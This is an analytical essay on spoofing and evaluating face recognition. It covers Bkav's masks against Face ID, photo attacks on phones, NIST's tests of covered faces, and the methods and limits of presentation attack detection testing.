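The result was surprising because Bkav's mask was less expensive and much cruder than masks that had failed. WIRED's *We Tried Really Hard To Beat Face ID—and Failed (So Far)* (2017) describes how the magazine spent thousands of dollars on lifelike masks of a staff writer's face. A professional makeup artist made them in five materials, and none unlocked the phone.

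A few days later, Bkav's vice president, Ngo Tuan Anh, showed the mask to journalists. According to Reuters' *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple's iPhone X* (2017), he unlocked the phone several times, first with his own face and then with the mask, and it appeared to work each time. But he declined to enroll his face again in front of the journalists. He said the phone and the mask had to be at very specific angles, and refining the mask could take up to nine hours.

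Without a fresh enrolment, the phone might have adapted to the mask. If the mask had narrowly failed and someone had then entered the passcode, Face ID would have added the mask to the owner's stored data. After a few repetitions, the phone might accept the mask easily. Such a demonstration would be poor evidence about security, since a thief who knew the passcode would not need a mask.

Ars Technica's *Hackers say they broke Apple's Face ID. Here's why we're not convinced* (2017) called this distinction crucial and described Bkav's answers as evasive. Bkav replied that it did not matter whether Face ID learned new images, but that the company had followed a rule of "absolutely no passcode" while making the mask. That rule would have prevented the most obvious kind of adaptation but not all adaptation, because Face ID can also keep templates from successful matches.

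The rule is also hard to reconcile with the many failures Anh described to Reuters, because the phone requires a passcode after five failed matches. Perhaps the owner unlocked it with his own face between attempts. When asked about the limit, Bkav said it mattered for a practical attack but not for a proof of concept.

At a press conference on 15 November, Bkav also argued that the phone had not learned the mask. It said a phone that had learned the mask would unlock for it from a different position or angle, and this phone would not. This is weak evidence, because a template that the phone had captured from one angle might work only from that angle.

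Bkav's second demonstration was better because it gave the phone almost no opportunity to adapt between enrolment and the test. On 27 November, Bkav released a video of a new mask, costing about $200, that it called "the artificial twin". According to MacRumors' *iPhone X Face ID Again Unlocked With Mask* (2017), the demonstrator reset Face ID on camera, enrolled his face with the attention settings on, and unlocked the phone once normally. The mask, whose eyes could not move, then unlocked the phone at the first attempt.

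After the first mask, Bkav had warned only people such as national leaders and heads of large companies. It now advised everyone against using Face ID for business transactions.

### How strong the evidence is

Outside experts mostly questioned how much work the attack took. In *Security company says a mask fooled Face ID on iPhone X* (Johnson, 2017), Paul Norris of the security company Tripwire points out that Bkav had not disclosed how many attempts it needed. A real attacker would have five attempts and at most 48 hours.

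The limit on attempts makes a large difference. Suppose each new version of a mask has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. Someone who can try 300 versions has about a 95% chance of succeeding, while a thief with five attempts has about a 5% chance. Bkav had the owner of the face in the room and about a week to work, so its success does not show what a thief could achieve. The second video shows a finished mask but not the attempts that came before it, so it does not settle this either.

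Bkav also had unusually good facial data. WIRED's *Hackers Claim to Break Face ID a Week After iPhone X Release* (2017) reports that Bkav's researchers spent about five minutes scanning their test subject's face. iDrop News' *Bkav Warns Face ID Isn't Secure Enough for 'Very Important People'* reports that a Bkav spokesperson told Forbes the second mask was based on images from a 3D scanning booth. Bkav claimed that an attacker could gather the necessary data without the victim noticing, but neither demonstration tested this.

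No independent team seems to have replicated either mask. NPR could not verify the first demonstration, and Apple would not comment on it. In *Apple FaceID Hacked* (2017), the security expert Bruce Schneier noted that Bkav's claim was unconfirmed but wrote that he had "no doubt it's true". He did not think the result was a reason to stop using Face ID.

Schneier is probably right. Bkav had broken face recognition on several makers' laptops about nine years earlier, and it says it also bypassed the iris scanner on Samsung's Galaxy S8 in 2017. In its second video, Bkav answered the most serious objection to the first. But Bkav sells phones that compete with Apple's, and it made both videos itself. A mask probably opened an iPhone X at least once under favourable conditions, but the evidence cannot show how often the same method would work on other faces.

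The danger to ordinary owners also depends on the cost of attacking each one. A mask of one person's face opens only that person's phone, whereas the trucker's tarpaulin at the toll gate works on every trip and would work for any other trucker. MacRumors compares the case with Touch ID, which people fooled with fake fingerprints soon after its release in 2013. There is little evidence that those methods came into wide use.

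### Were masks unanticipated?

Apple had anticipated masks in general. At the launch event on 12 September 2017, two months before Bkav's video, Schiller said that Apple's engineers had worked with professional mask makers and makeup artists in Hollywood. He showed some of the masks and said the engineers had used them to train the network. The white paper also names masks as a threat.

It is harder to determine whether Apple had anticipated this kind of mask. According to Bkav, Apple trained its network on real faces and on complete, lifelike masks, so the network could recognise only "a 100% real face or a 100% fake one". An object that combined features of both would fall between the two groups.

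Bkav's explanation is plausible, because a classifier's response to an object unlike its training examples is hard to predict. It also fits WIRED's experience, since WIRED's complete masks failed and Bkav's cruder one succeeded. But Bkav did not know what was in Apple's training data, and it offered the explanation after it had a mask that worked. Someone would need to test many masks of both kinds and compare how often each fooled Face ID.

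Another possibility is that Apple's collection included composite masks, and the network learned to reject most but not all of them. WIRED points out that Schiller never said every mask Apple tried had failed to fool Face ID. Or Apple may have known that a well-resourced attacker with a scan of the owner's face could get in, and decided that a phone lock did not need to stop such a person. It had already openly accepted a similar risk when it advised people worried about a twin unlocking their phone to use a passcode.

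Bkav calls the weakness "foreseeable" and says that it predicted it as soon as it saw the launch event, but it published no prediction at the time to support this. Still, a team that had commissioned masks from Hollywood artists could also have asked them for cruder ones. If Apple did not, the composite mask was a foreseeable input that it omitted. Without a record of the training data, it is unclear whether that happened or whether Apple knew of the risk and accepted it.

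An omission would be understandable, because a designer imagining an attack on face recognition naturally thinks of a better copy of a face. An attacker needs only something that the software accepts, even if people find it completely unconvincing. Preparing the network with increasingly lifelike masks would therefore address one kind of attack but could leave others untested.

### Photographs and phones without depth sensors

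Most phones with face unlock are open to a much simpler attack than a mask, which is a photograph of the owner. Their front camera records a flat image, and a good photograph reproduces much of what the camera would record from the owner's face, so the software has to look for subtler signs of life, such as movement or the way skin reflects light. Face ID also measures depth, and Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* notes that a printed or digital photograph contains no depth information. A mask has depth, so a depth sensor cannot reject it for being flat.

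The British consumer group Which? tested 208 phones from October 2022 onwards by showing them a printed photograph of the owner. The photograph fooled 133 of them (64%), from thirteen brands including Samsung, Motorola, Xiaomi and Oppo. Which?'s *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo* reports that none of the group's tests fooled Face ID.

The failure rate rose for several years. Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* reported that 19 of 48 phones in an early batch failed, or 40%. The rate was 53% for 2023 and 72% for 2024, then improved by 13% in 2025. If that 13% is a relative change, like the 35% rise Which? gives for 2024, about 63% of phones failed in 2025.

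TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports similar results from a consumers' association. A photo unlocked 92 (69%) of the 133 phones that the association had tested since June 2023 and that were still on sale in July 2026, up from 43% three years earlier. The two groups may have tested many of the same models, so their results cannot be treated as fully independent. Both figures are based on models, not phones sold, so they do not show the share of phone owners at risk.

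In 2018, a Forbes reporter commissioned a 3D-printed copy of his own head and presented it to four Android models and an iPhone X. The head unlocked all four Android phones but not the iPhone, according to *3D-printed heads let hackers* (Whittaker, 2018). The test did not replicate Bkav's work, because the head was a different kind of artefact. It also does not show which part of Face ID stopped the attempt, since the iPhone does not display a reason when a face is rejected.

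| Test | Artefact | Result with Face ID | Result with other phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED, 2017 | Full masks in five materials | None opened it | – |
| Bkav, 10–15 November 2017 | Composite mask | Opened; enrolment not shown | – |
| Bkav, 27 November 2017 | Second mask | Opened at first attempt after enrolment on video | – |
| Forbes test in Whittaker, 2018 | 3D-printed head | Did not open | Opened 4 of 4 Android models |
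| Which?, from October 2022 | Printed photograph | Did not open | Opened 133 of the 208 phones in the whole test |

Phone makers know that flat-camera systems are weak, and other software on the phone limits the damage. Android bars third-party apps from using the weaker systems to sign users in or confirm important actions, and some banking apps accept face recognition only on iPhones. Samsung tells customers that face recognition is meant for convenience, not high security, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Samsung's Galaxy S26 detects spoofs adequately, but the S25 does not. A thief with a photograph of the owner may still unlock a weaker phone and open any app left logged in.

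In November 2026, Apple began testing its own flat-camera system on the folding iPhone Duo, which lacks the depth sensor that Face ID needs. A trial version of the phone's software added face unlock through the camera on the outer screen. AppleInsider's *Apple's face unlock for iPhone Duo works well, avoids Android's issues* (2026) said that a photo could not trick it. Three days later, *博主实测翻车* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reported that a blogger had published a video of a photo tricking the system.

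The two reports need different amounts of evidence, because one genuine success is enough to disprove the claim that photos never work, but no number of failed attempts would prove it. However, the blogger's video, like Bkav's first one, leaves unclear what the phone had stored before recording began, and Apple may change the software before release.

Apple had restricted the feature before the video appeared. It unlocks only the outer screen while the phone is folded, cannot approve payments or fill in passwords, and requires a fingerprint or passcode after 45 minutes without an unlock. Those limits suggest Apple considered the system less trustworthy than Face ID and accepted the remaining risk.

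## Face coverings in 2020

Few people ever made a mask to fool a phone, but many wore medical or cloth face coverings with no intent to deceive. Within weeks in the spring of 2020, people in much of the world began covering their noses and mouths in public, and phones and border gates that had recognised them for years began to reject them.

This was covariate shift, because the pictures changed but the correct answer (same person or not) stayed the same. It was also close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition for nearly everyone at once. Developers had already finished their algorithms, and no attacker was looking for weak spots.

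### Two errors and one threshold

A face-matching algorithm compares two images, such as a passport photo and a picture from a camera at a border gate, and returns a score for how similar they are. The gate's operator chooses a threshold T, and the gate opens for any score of T or higher. A *false rejection* turns away the passport's real owner, and a *false acceptance* lets in somebody else:

false rejection rate = share of same-person comparisons that score below T

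false acceptance rate = share of different-person comparisons that score T or higher

The second is the false match rate that Apple gives for Face ID. For a given algorithm and set of images, lowering T cannot reduce false rejections without increasing false acceptances.

Suppose a face recognition algorithm gives two photographs of different people an average similarity score of 20 and two photographs of the same person an average of 90, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 62.6 then accepts one stranger in 100,000 and rejects 0.3% of genuine travellers. If the travellers cover their faces, the algorithm has less to compare, and the average same-person score falls to 70. The operator can keep the threshold or lower it.

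| Threshold | Covered travellers rejected | Strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 62.6 | 23% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 53.6 | 5% | 1 in 2,600 |
| 42.6 | 0.3% | 1 in 84 |

If one person a day tried to get through with a random stranger's passport, the gate would let someone through about every 270 years at the first setting, every 7 years at the second and every 12 weeks at the third. Real impostors would succeed more often at every setting, since they would pick a passport with a photo that looks like them.

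### Drawing coverings on six million photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing test of face-matching algorithms, open to developers anywhere. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 89 of these algorithms on covered faces. NIST had received them before mid-March 2020, and their developers did not expect them to be tested this way.

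The team did not have the time or resources to photograph people wearing coverings, so it drew coverings digitally on existing pictures. Software located key points on each face and used them to paint a solid shape over the nose and mouth. The 5.2 million altered pictures came from webcams at US border crossings. The algorithms compared them with about a million uncovered portraits from applications for immigration benefits, much as a border gate compares a traveller's face with a passport photo. The team kept each algorithm's match threshold at the level that gave one false match in 100,000 on uncovered faces.

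The most accurate algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of uncovered travellers and about 5% of those with the largest covering, which hid around 70% of the face. That is a good result for software working mainly from eyes and foreheads. But the median algorithm made about 25 times as many false rejections when faces had a covering of ordinary height, and some algorithms that did well on uncovered faces rejected 20% to 50% of covered ones.

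Error rates on uncovered faces were a poor guide to which algorithms would work well on covered ones. Paravision's algorithm rejected 0.88% of uncovered travellers and ASUSTek's rejected 0.90%. With a wide, light-blue covering of ordinary height, the rates rose to 2.8% for Paravision's and 36.2% for ASUSTek's.

False acceptances usually fell, though by less than half, so coverings mostly reduced convenience rather than security. A traveller whom the gate rejects can normally face the camera properly and try again. Ngan and colleagues point out that a second attempt may not help when the algorithm can't handle the covering, because the new picture has the same problem.

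### Shape, height and colour

How much of the face the covering hid made the largest difference. For the median algorithm, a covering that ended just below the nose multiplied false rejections by about 10, and one that reached nearly to the eyes multiplied them by about 36. The team tested the low version because an operator could ask people to pull their covering below the nose for a moment, although this reduces protection against infection. Wide coverings caused nearly twice as many false rejections as rounder ones like the N95, which leave more of the cheeks visible.

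Most algorithms also did worse with black coverings than with light-blue ones, for unknown reasons. That November the same team published a second report, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, which added white and red. One algorithm from the company Cyberlink rejected 13.7% of travellers in light-blue coverings and 42.9% in red ones of the same shape. Some of these rejections occurred because the algorithm failed to produce a template, which usually means that it did not find a face. But this happened with only 7.2% of red coverings and 2.9% of light-blue ones, so most of the extra rejections must have come from later errors in locating the facial features or comparing them.

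Drawing coverings on existing photographs let the team change one thing at a time, which is harder to do with real travellers. But the drawn coverings had no patterns or logos, and the software fitted each one to its face. Because they were added after the photographs were taken, the tests also could not show how a covering affects the camera. A real dark covering can make a camera brighten the whole picture and overexpose the eyes, and some cameras may not focus on a covered face.

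Such problems at the camera could be large. In 2021 the US Department of Homeland Security tested 50 combinations of cameras and matching algorithms, focusing particularly on face coverings. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* reports that three quarters of the errors arose while taking the photograph and the rest in matching. Not all of those errors were due to coverings, but NIST's method leaves out the photography stage, where most of them occurred, so its rejection rates may well understate how often real gates reject people.

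### Algorithms submitted after the pandemic began

The November report added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March, for a total of 152. The table gives false rejection rates for some developers' older and newer algorithms, again with a wide, light-blue covering of ordinary height.

| Developer | Older: uncovered | Older: covered | Newer: uncovered | Newer: covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
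| Idemia | 1.1% | 64.7% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Tevian | 0.6% | 50.4% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| iQIYI | 1.3% | 28.7% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Moontime | 0.8% | 27.0% | 0.4% | 7.1% |
| VisionLabs | 0.3% | 5.8% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| Rank One | 1.3% | 54.7% | 0.7% | 54.5% |

Ngan and colleagues did not know which developers had adapted their algorithms to face coverings. But over nine months, Idemia's error rate fell by a factor of twelve on covered faces and only by half on uncovered ones, which is hard to explain unless the company trained on covered faces or redesigned the algorithm for them.

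NIST chose the first five developers as examples of progress, so they are not typical. Rank One's November 2020 algorithm was no better on covered faces than its algorithm from a year earlier, although a June version had lowered the error rate to 34.5%. Across all the algorithms, an ordinary covering at first multiplied the median false rejection rate by about 28, and later by about 21.

Two older algorithms led the ranking. Deepglint's, submitted in November 2019, came first and rejected 2.4%, and Paravision's, submitted that December, came second. Biometric Update's *NIST face biometrics accuracy update shows same top vendors* had already reported in October 2020 that a new algorithm, from Xforward AI, ranked third. The two older algorithms may have been trained on many partly hidden faces, but NIST cannot tell because it tests each algorithm as a black box.

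The second report also found that when both photographs showed a face covering, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at an unchanged threshold. This might happen when an airport photographs a traveller at check-in and again at boarding. A false match rate of 1 in 100,000 would rise to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, probably because two strangers in similar coverings look alike over most of the face. Plain drawn coverings probably exaggerate this effect, but surgical masks are nearly as uniform.

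Only Idemia's new algorithm and one from Pensees kept a roughly constant false match rate regardless of which photographs showed covered faces. Ngan and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could do this by first checking for a covering and, if it finds one in either photograph, comparing only the area around the eyes. Handling both covered and uncovered faces takes more computing, and Biometric Update reports that NIST raised the time allowed for extracting features from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds.

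### Apple's three remedies

Loosening Face ID's threshold for everyone would have meant abandoning Apple's figure of one in a million for the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone. Apple instead tried three other approaches over two years.

The first change, in May 2020, let users reach the passcode field faster. When an iPhone detected a covered face, it showed the field as soon as the user swiped up, instead of trying face recognition again. This left face recognition as secure as before but still unusable for people in masks. They had to type their passcodes many times a day in shops and on trains, where others could watch.

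In April 2021, Apple began letting Apple Watch owners unlock their phones through the watch if the watch was unlocked, on the wrist and close by. The phone checked for a covered face but not whose face it was, so anyone wearing a face covering could open it while the owner was nearby. The watch vibrated when this happened and offered a button to lock the phone again. Apple did not allow this method for payments or app sign-ins.

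The third remedy came in March 2022, when Face ID began to recognise people wearing masks from the area around their eyes. This also worked for payments. It required an iPhone 12 or later and did not work with sunglasses, and people who wore ordinary glasses had to enrol with them on. Apple says the chance of a random stranger unlocking the phone is still below one in a million, but it warns users during setup that Face ID is most accurate when it uses the full face.

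Both statements can be true. When the algorithm has less of the face to compare, keeping the same false match rate requires a threshold that rejects more genuine users. Apple does not appear to have published a false rejection rate for either setting, so the size of the increase is unknown. Someone making a mask of the owner might also have less of the face to copy.

By March 2022, many American states had already dropped their rules on face coverings. Idemia submitted its improved algorithm only about four months after the pandemic began, but an algorithm in a laboratory test doesn't have to run on millions of phones already sold or resist imitation masks.

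### Why developers could catch up

Developers had an unusually easy way to get training data. They could digitally add coverings to photographs they already had, as NIST had done, and the identity labels would still be correct because a covering does not change who is in a photograph. This method does not work for a change in inputs that also changes the correct label, or for one that nobody knows how to simulate.

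The problem became impossible to ignore because it affected so many people. In the border-gate example, with the threshold unchanged, covered travellers raise the overall false rejection rate from 0.3% to only about 0.5% if they make up 1% of the traffic. If they make up 80%, the overall rate is above 18%. The algorithm is equally bad at recognising covered faces in both cases, but the low overall rate hides this when few travellers are covered.

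Face coverings were foreseeable. Ngan and colleagues list medical settings, polluted air and laboratories among the situations in which people already wore them, and a nurse with an iPhone X would have noticed the problem right away. Apple may have decided that the passcode was a good enough fallback for such a small group. If so, the decision was reasonable only until nearly everyone began wearing coverings.

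Most of the errors were also easy to notice because they were false rejections. A person stopped at a gate knows something has gone wrong and complains. False matches between two covered faces are much harder to notice, because a stranger who gets through has no reason to report it. NIST found them only by running 200 million comparisons between different people.

In November 2020, the best algorithms rejected between 2.4% and 5% of travellers with an ordinary covering, about the same share as the best algorithms of mid-2017 rejected without coverings. NIST kept the test open and renamed it in July 2023. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a vendor's page, counts 263 submissions and ranks the company's own algorithm third on covered faces. The rank doesn't show the algorithm's error rate, but with so many more submissions since 2020, today's best algorithms are probably more accurate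 than the 2020 figures suggest.

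## Testing face recognition against attacks it was not trained on

Developers could adapt to face coverings partly because everyone could see what the new input looked like, but an attacker has no reason to show them an artefact in advance. Presentation attack detection therefore has to cope with artefacts its developers never photographed. Testers can measure a limited version of this ability by withholding some kinds of attack from the detector until the test.

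### Two error rates, one of them split by type

Most such tests take their terms from an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose second edition appeared in January 2023. In it, ISO/IEC (2023) set out how to test attack detection and report the results, and they classify the known types of attack. The two main measures are:

attack error rate = share of attacks of a given type that the detector accepts as genuine

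genuine-user error rate = share of genuine presentations that the detector flags as attacks

The official names for these error rates are attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). A detector usually returns a suspicion score, and the operator chooses the threshold for flagging someone. As in face matching, this choice trades one error against the other, so a detector that flags everybody has an APCER of 0% but a BPCER of 100%.

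Testers report attack error separately for each type of artefact because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a detector misses 1% of attacks of nine types and 60% of attacks of a tenth. The average over the ten types is

(9 × 1% + 60%) / 10 = 6.9%

An attacker who knows which type of artefact works will bring only that type. With five independent attempts, he has a 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99% chance of getting past the detector at least once. The chance calculated from the average is 1 − 0.931⁵ ≈ 30%, which would be a fair forecast if attackers picked their artefacts at random.

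Pooling all the attempts can be even more misleading, because testers usually have far more examples of some artefacts than of others.

### Leaving one type out

A leave-one-type-out experiment tests how a detector handles an attack type that was missing from its training data, which separate figures for each type don't show. Researchers train the detector on every type except one, test it on the missing type, and repeat this until each type has been left out once.

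Earlier studies of unfamiliar attacks had covered only printed photos and replayed videos. In *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing*, Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues (2019) tested 13 types of attack, including five kinds of mask, three kinds of makeup and three partial disguises. They collected 968 videos of attacks and 660 of live faces. In each round, they trained the system on 12 attack types and 80% of the live videos, then tested it on the remaining type and the other live videos, which showed different people.

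The researchers also fixed the threshold before testing. Tuning it to the held-out attack afterwards would have used information that operators do not have about a new artefact.

Their detector sorts each image through three two-way splits into one of eight groups, and each group has its own classifier for live and fake faces. To make a split, the training program finds the direction v in which the known attacks differ most from one another. It then calculates

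φ(x) = (x − μ) · v

where x is a list of numbers describing the image and μ is the average list. Images with a negative result go left and the others go right. Nobody tells the program which attacks are masks and which are photographs. The hope is that an unfamiliar attack will land among the known attacks it most resembles, where the classifier has learned what to look for.

The table compares this tree network with a detector that three of the same researchers had published a year earlier. Each mask row shows the result when that type of mask was left out of training.

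| Held-out type | Earlier detector: attacks missed | Earlier detector: genuine flagged | Tree network: attacks missed | Tree network: genuine flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half mask | 27.7% | 10.9% | 0.7% | 29.3% |
| Silicone mask | 18.2% | 11.6% | 24.5% | 12.8% |
| Transparent mask | 97.8% | 6.2% | 58.6% | 13.4% |
| Paper mask | 8.3% | 7.8% | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Mannequin | 16.2% | 9.3% | 3.8% | 23.0% |
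| Average of all 13 types | 38.3% | 8.9% | 17.1% | 16.6% |

On average, the tree network missed fewer than half as many attacks as the earlier detector, but it flagged nearly twice as many genuine faces. Much of the difference seems to come from where the fixed threshold fell. If each detector used the threshold at which its two error rates are equal, that rate would average 16.1% for the tree network and 17.0% for the earlier detector, and the tree network would do slightly worse on half masks. Liu and colleagues argue that results at a preset threshold matter more, because an operator has no examples of the new attack to adjust it with. This is a good reason to use their measure, but at the preset threshold the tree network flagged genuine faces one time in six, which few people would accept from a phone.

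The comparison is also biased on printed photos and replayed videos, because the researchers collecting those attacks kept the videos that the earlier detector had accepted as live.

Transparent masks were the hardest kind of mask for both detectors. Heavy makeup that hides the wearer's identity was even harder to detect. The tree network missed 73% of these makeup attacks, and the earlier detector missed all of them. The tree network's learned features for transparent masks and for this makeup were close to those for live faces. This makes sense because real skin shows through a transparent mask, and makeup is worn on a real face.

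Some masks would also not fit neatly into any of the five categories, such as the ones Bkav made to fool Face ID, which combined printed and handmade parts.

### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

Commercial developers rarely publish what they trained on, so an outsider cannot hold a type of attack out of their training data. The next best option is to keep the contents of the test secret. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers this way at NIST. They used about 20,000 images and videos of nine types of attack and about 21,000 of genuine faces.

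All nine attack types were publicly documented, so any developer could have prepared for them, but nobody outside NIST knew which ones it had chosen. The results therefore mix attacks that an algorithm had trained on with attacks that were new to it, and NIST cannot tell them apart. After the test, the team named only the types that several developers detected well.

All 82 algorithms checked for impersonation, in which the attacker tries to pass as someone else. The table shows the share of these attacks that some of the best algorithms missed in still images when each was set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine faces as attacks. The median covers all 82 algorithms, and the last column gives the share missed when the team added the four algorithms' scores together.

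| Attack | CyberLink | ID R&D | STCON | Kakao Brain | Median of 82 | Four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 18% | 10% | 13% | 7% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 1% | 2% | 0% | 49% | 82% | 0% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 13% | 42% | 19% | 66% | 92% | 10% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 1.2% | 42% | 72% | 6% | 89% | 0.6% |
| Photo or screen | 1.6% | 0% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 40% | 0% |
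| Photo or screen, zoomed | 60% | 0.5% | 6% | 3.1% | 41% | 0% |

No algorithm did well on every type. CyberLink's missed the fewest attacks of types 4 and 7, but it missed 60% of photos and screens when the image was zoomed in. ID R&D's was almost perfect on photos and screens but missed 42% of both type 4 and type 7. The simple average of the miss rates in the six rows is about 16% for both algorithms, although an attacker would need a different artefact to fool each one.

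Photos and screens were the easiest type to detect, and four algorithms missed none of them in the unzoomed images. Type 4 was the hardest, and even the best algorithm missed 13% of these attacks. To catch 99% of them, any of the algorithms would have had to flag at least 20% of genuine faces.

The median algorithm missed more than four in five of the silicone masks, although Ngan and colleagues describe their detection as well supported by multiple developers, and STCON's algorithm caught all of them. The test had only 207 images of silicone masks, and even if these were independent, catching all 207 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%. They were also such a small part of the 9,352 impersonation stills that an algorithm that missed every silicone mask and nothing else would have had a pooled error of about 2%.

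The zoomed images were close-ups of photos and screens in which the edges of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands were out of view. CyberLink's error went from 1.6% to 60%, and another strong algorithm, from Alice Biometrics, went from 0% to 22%. Those algorithms had probably learned to look for frames and fingers, as the roadside detector in the first section had learned a video-game texture. An attacker only has to hold the photo closer to the camera. (The report's summary says that zooming raised errors for all algorithms, but its detailed results include several that improved, such as one from PXL Vision that went from 37% to 19%.)

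An algorithm's rank also depends on which error rate the tester holds fixed. One of iProov's algorithms failed to process 1.6% of genuine images, and NIST counts every failure as a flag. No threshold could therefore lower its share of flagged genuine images to 1%, so the table lists it as missing every attack. But when NIST limited missed attacks of type 1 to 1%, the same algorithm flagged 6.9% of genuine faces, the lowest rate of all 82 algorithms. A few algorithms listed as missing every attack for this reason make the medians look slightly worse than they should.

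Combining the four algorithms worked so well because they had different weaknesses. But the team chose them after seeing how they did on these same images, so the figures are probably optimistic for new attacks. Running the four one after another would also be slow, taking about 11 seconds per image on NIST's machines.

In a second task, 27 of the algorithms tried to detect people hiding their identity. This task counted ordinary face coverings as attacks, and two algorithms detected all 1,209 of them. But whether a covering is an attack depends partly on the wearer's intention, which a camera cannot record. At a border gate in 2020, flagging every covered face would have been a serious failure, because nearly all of them belonged to genuine travellers.

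### Preparing for an artefact nobody has photographed

The oldest approach is to model only genuine faces and flag anything outside the model. It needs no attack data, so in principle it can detect new kinds of artefact as well as known ones. But images of genuine faces vary a great deal with lighting, glasses and cameras. A model loose enough to accept all of them can also accept a good mask, and a stricter one rejects some genuine users.

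Liu and colleagues compared a detector trained only on genuine faces with their tree network, which had also learned from other attacks, on older collections of photo and video attacks. They measured how often a randomly chosen attack got a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine face, where guessing gives 50%. The genuine-only detector averaged 78.7% and the tree network 95.9%. Training on some attacks therefore seems to help detect others. The older, genuine-only detector also relied on hand-designed image features, though, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

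Another approach, *domain generalisation*, addresses the problem that older detectors often got much worse when the lighting or background changed. Developers train on several collections at once, made with different cameras, rooms and people, and discourage the network from using any feature that works in only one of them. This prepares a detector for familiar attacks in new settings, but not necessarily for new kinds of attack. If all the collections contain only photos and screens, a feature that works in every one of them may still be useless against a mask.

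Additional sensors can detect attacks by their physical properties, which reduces the reliance on training. A depth sensor like Face ID's can reject a photograph for being flat, but this check doesn't catch a mask, which has depth. An infrared camera can pick up differences between skin and other materials, and some methods estimate a pulse from slight colour changes in a video of the face. These checks fail when an attack lacks the physical difference they measure. Someone wearing a half mask or heavy makeup probably still has enough bare or thinly covered skin to show a pulse. Earlier detectors looked for blinking, but attackers got past them by cutting eye holes in photographs. Extra sensors also cost money, and they can't help a passport office that receives a picture taken with a shop's ordinary camera.

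Vision-language models learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures, so developers can add an attack type by describing it. A developer can use such a model to check whether an image looks more like "a live face" or "a person in a rubber mask" without collecting any photographs of rubber masks. This works best for attacks that a caption writer would notice. Captions seldom mention a printer's faint dot pattern or the way silicone scatters light, and a caption writer fooled by a realistic mask would probably describe it as a face. Somebody also still has to think of the description.

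### What a pass establishes

Buyers mostly rely on certificates from commercial testing laboratories. The ISO/IEC standard covers how to test and report results. Laboratories and certification schemes add attack levels, which rise roughly with the cost and skill an attack requires. Level 1 typically involves printed photos and screens, and Level 3 involves elaborate masks.

Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab* describes the evidence behind one of these passes. The laboratory BixeLab made four types of artefact imitating five consenting people and carried out 100 attacks on phones running Oz Forensics' software. It also ran 50 genuine transactions with ten people, and the software made no errors in either set of tests.

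If the 100 attacks were independent, zero misses would rule out a true miss rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. If BixeLab divided the attacks equally, each type had 25, and the upper limit for any single type is about 11%. The error rate for genuine users could be as high as 6%. These limits are too low, because repeated attacks with similar masks of the same five faces are far from independent. The pass is therefore good evidence that the software can detect at least some attacks with expensive masks, but weak evidence of how well it would detect a fifth type.

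A certificate also applies to a particular product used in a particular way. Biometric Update's *presentation attack detection*, a page of news summaries, reports that the British company Yoti was the first to pass a new Level 3 test at the laboratory iBeta. In NIST's evaluation, Yoti's two algorithms had failed to process about 39% of the genuine images. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because NIST gave the algorithms archived pictures, while a finished product can ask its user to move into better light and try again.

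In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security tested this whole process with real users. According to Identy.io's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), its system was the only one of 18 vendors' systems that accepted no attacks. If so, the other 17 each accepted at least one, which suggests that attacks on finished systems still sometimes succeed. However, a vendor has reason to present its result well, and a count of zero means little without the number of attempts.

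### A held-out type is still one that somebody thought of

A leave-one-type-out experiment uses only artefacts that researchers have already identified and collected labelled videos of. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in a footnote. They distinguish *unseen* attacks, which designers know about but have left out of the training data, from *unknown* ones, which designers have never thought of, but then use "unknown" for both.

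An attack left out of training can still influence a network's design. Liu and colleagues tested several versions of their network on one held-out type, a partial disguise labelled "funny eye", and chose the version that did best. They then included that type among their 13 results.

A test can be useful without containing the next attack. The tree network was trained on four other kinds of mask and still missed 59% of transparent ones. This showed its developers, without anyone having to invent a new attack, that what it had learned about masks did not carry over to transparent ones. A detector that misses a known kind of attack left out of its training will probably also miss some that nobody has thought of yet.

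Success is much weaker evidence, because each attack type counts as a single observation of how a detector handles new types, however many thousand video frames it contains. Two of the 13 types fooled the tree network more than half the time. If future types were random draws from the same source, the share that fooled it this often could be anywhere from about 2% to 45%, and more footage of the same 13 types would not narrow that range. Attackers also try things until something works, so their attacks would not be random draws.

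Testers can copy this behaviour. The standard recommends iterative testing to find effective artefacts, according to a standards store's summary of ISO/IEC (2023). This means that testers change a mask that failed and try again, much as Bkav seems to have done. It is a harder test than presenting a fixed set of artefacts, because testers can look for attacks that fall between the listed categories.

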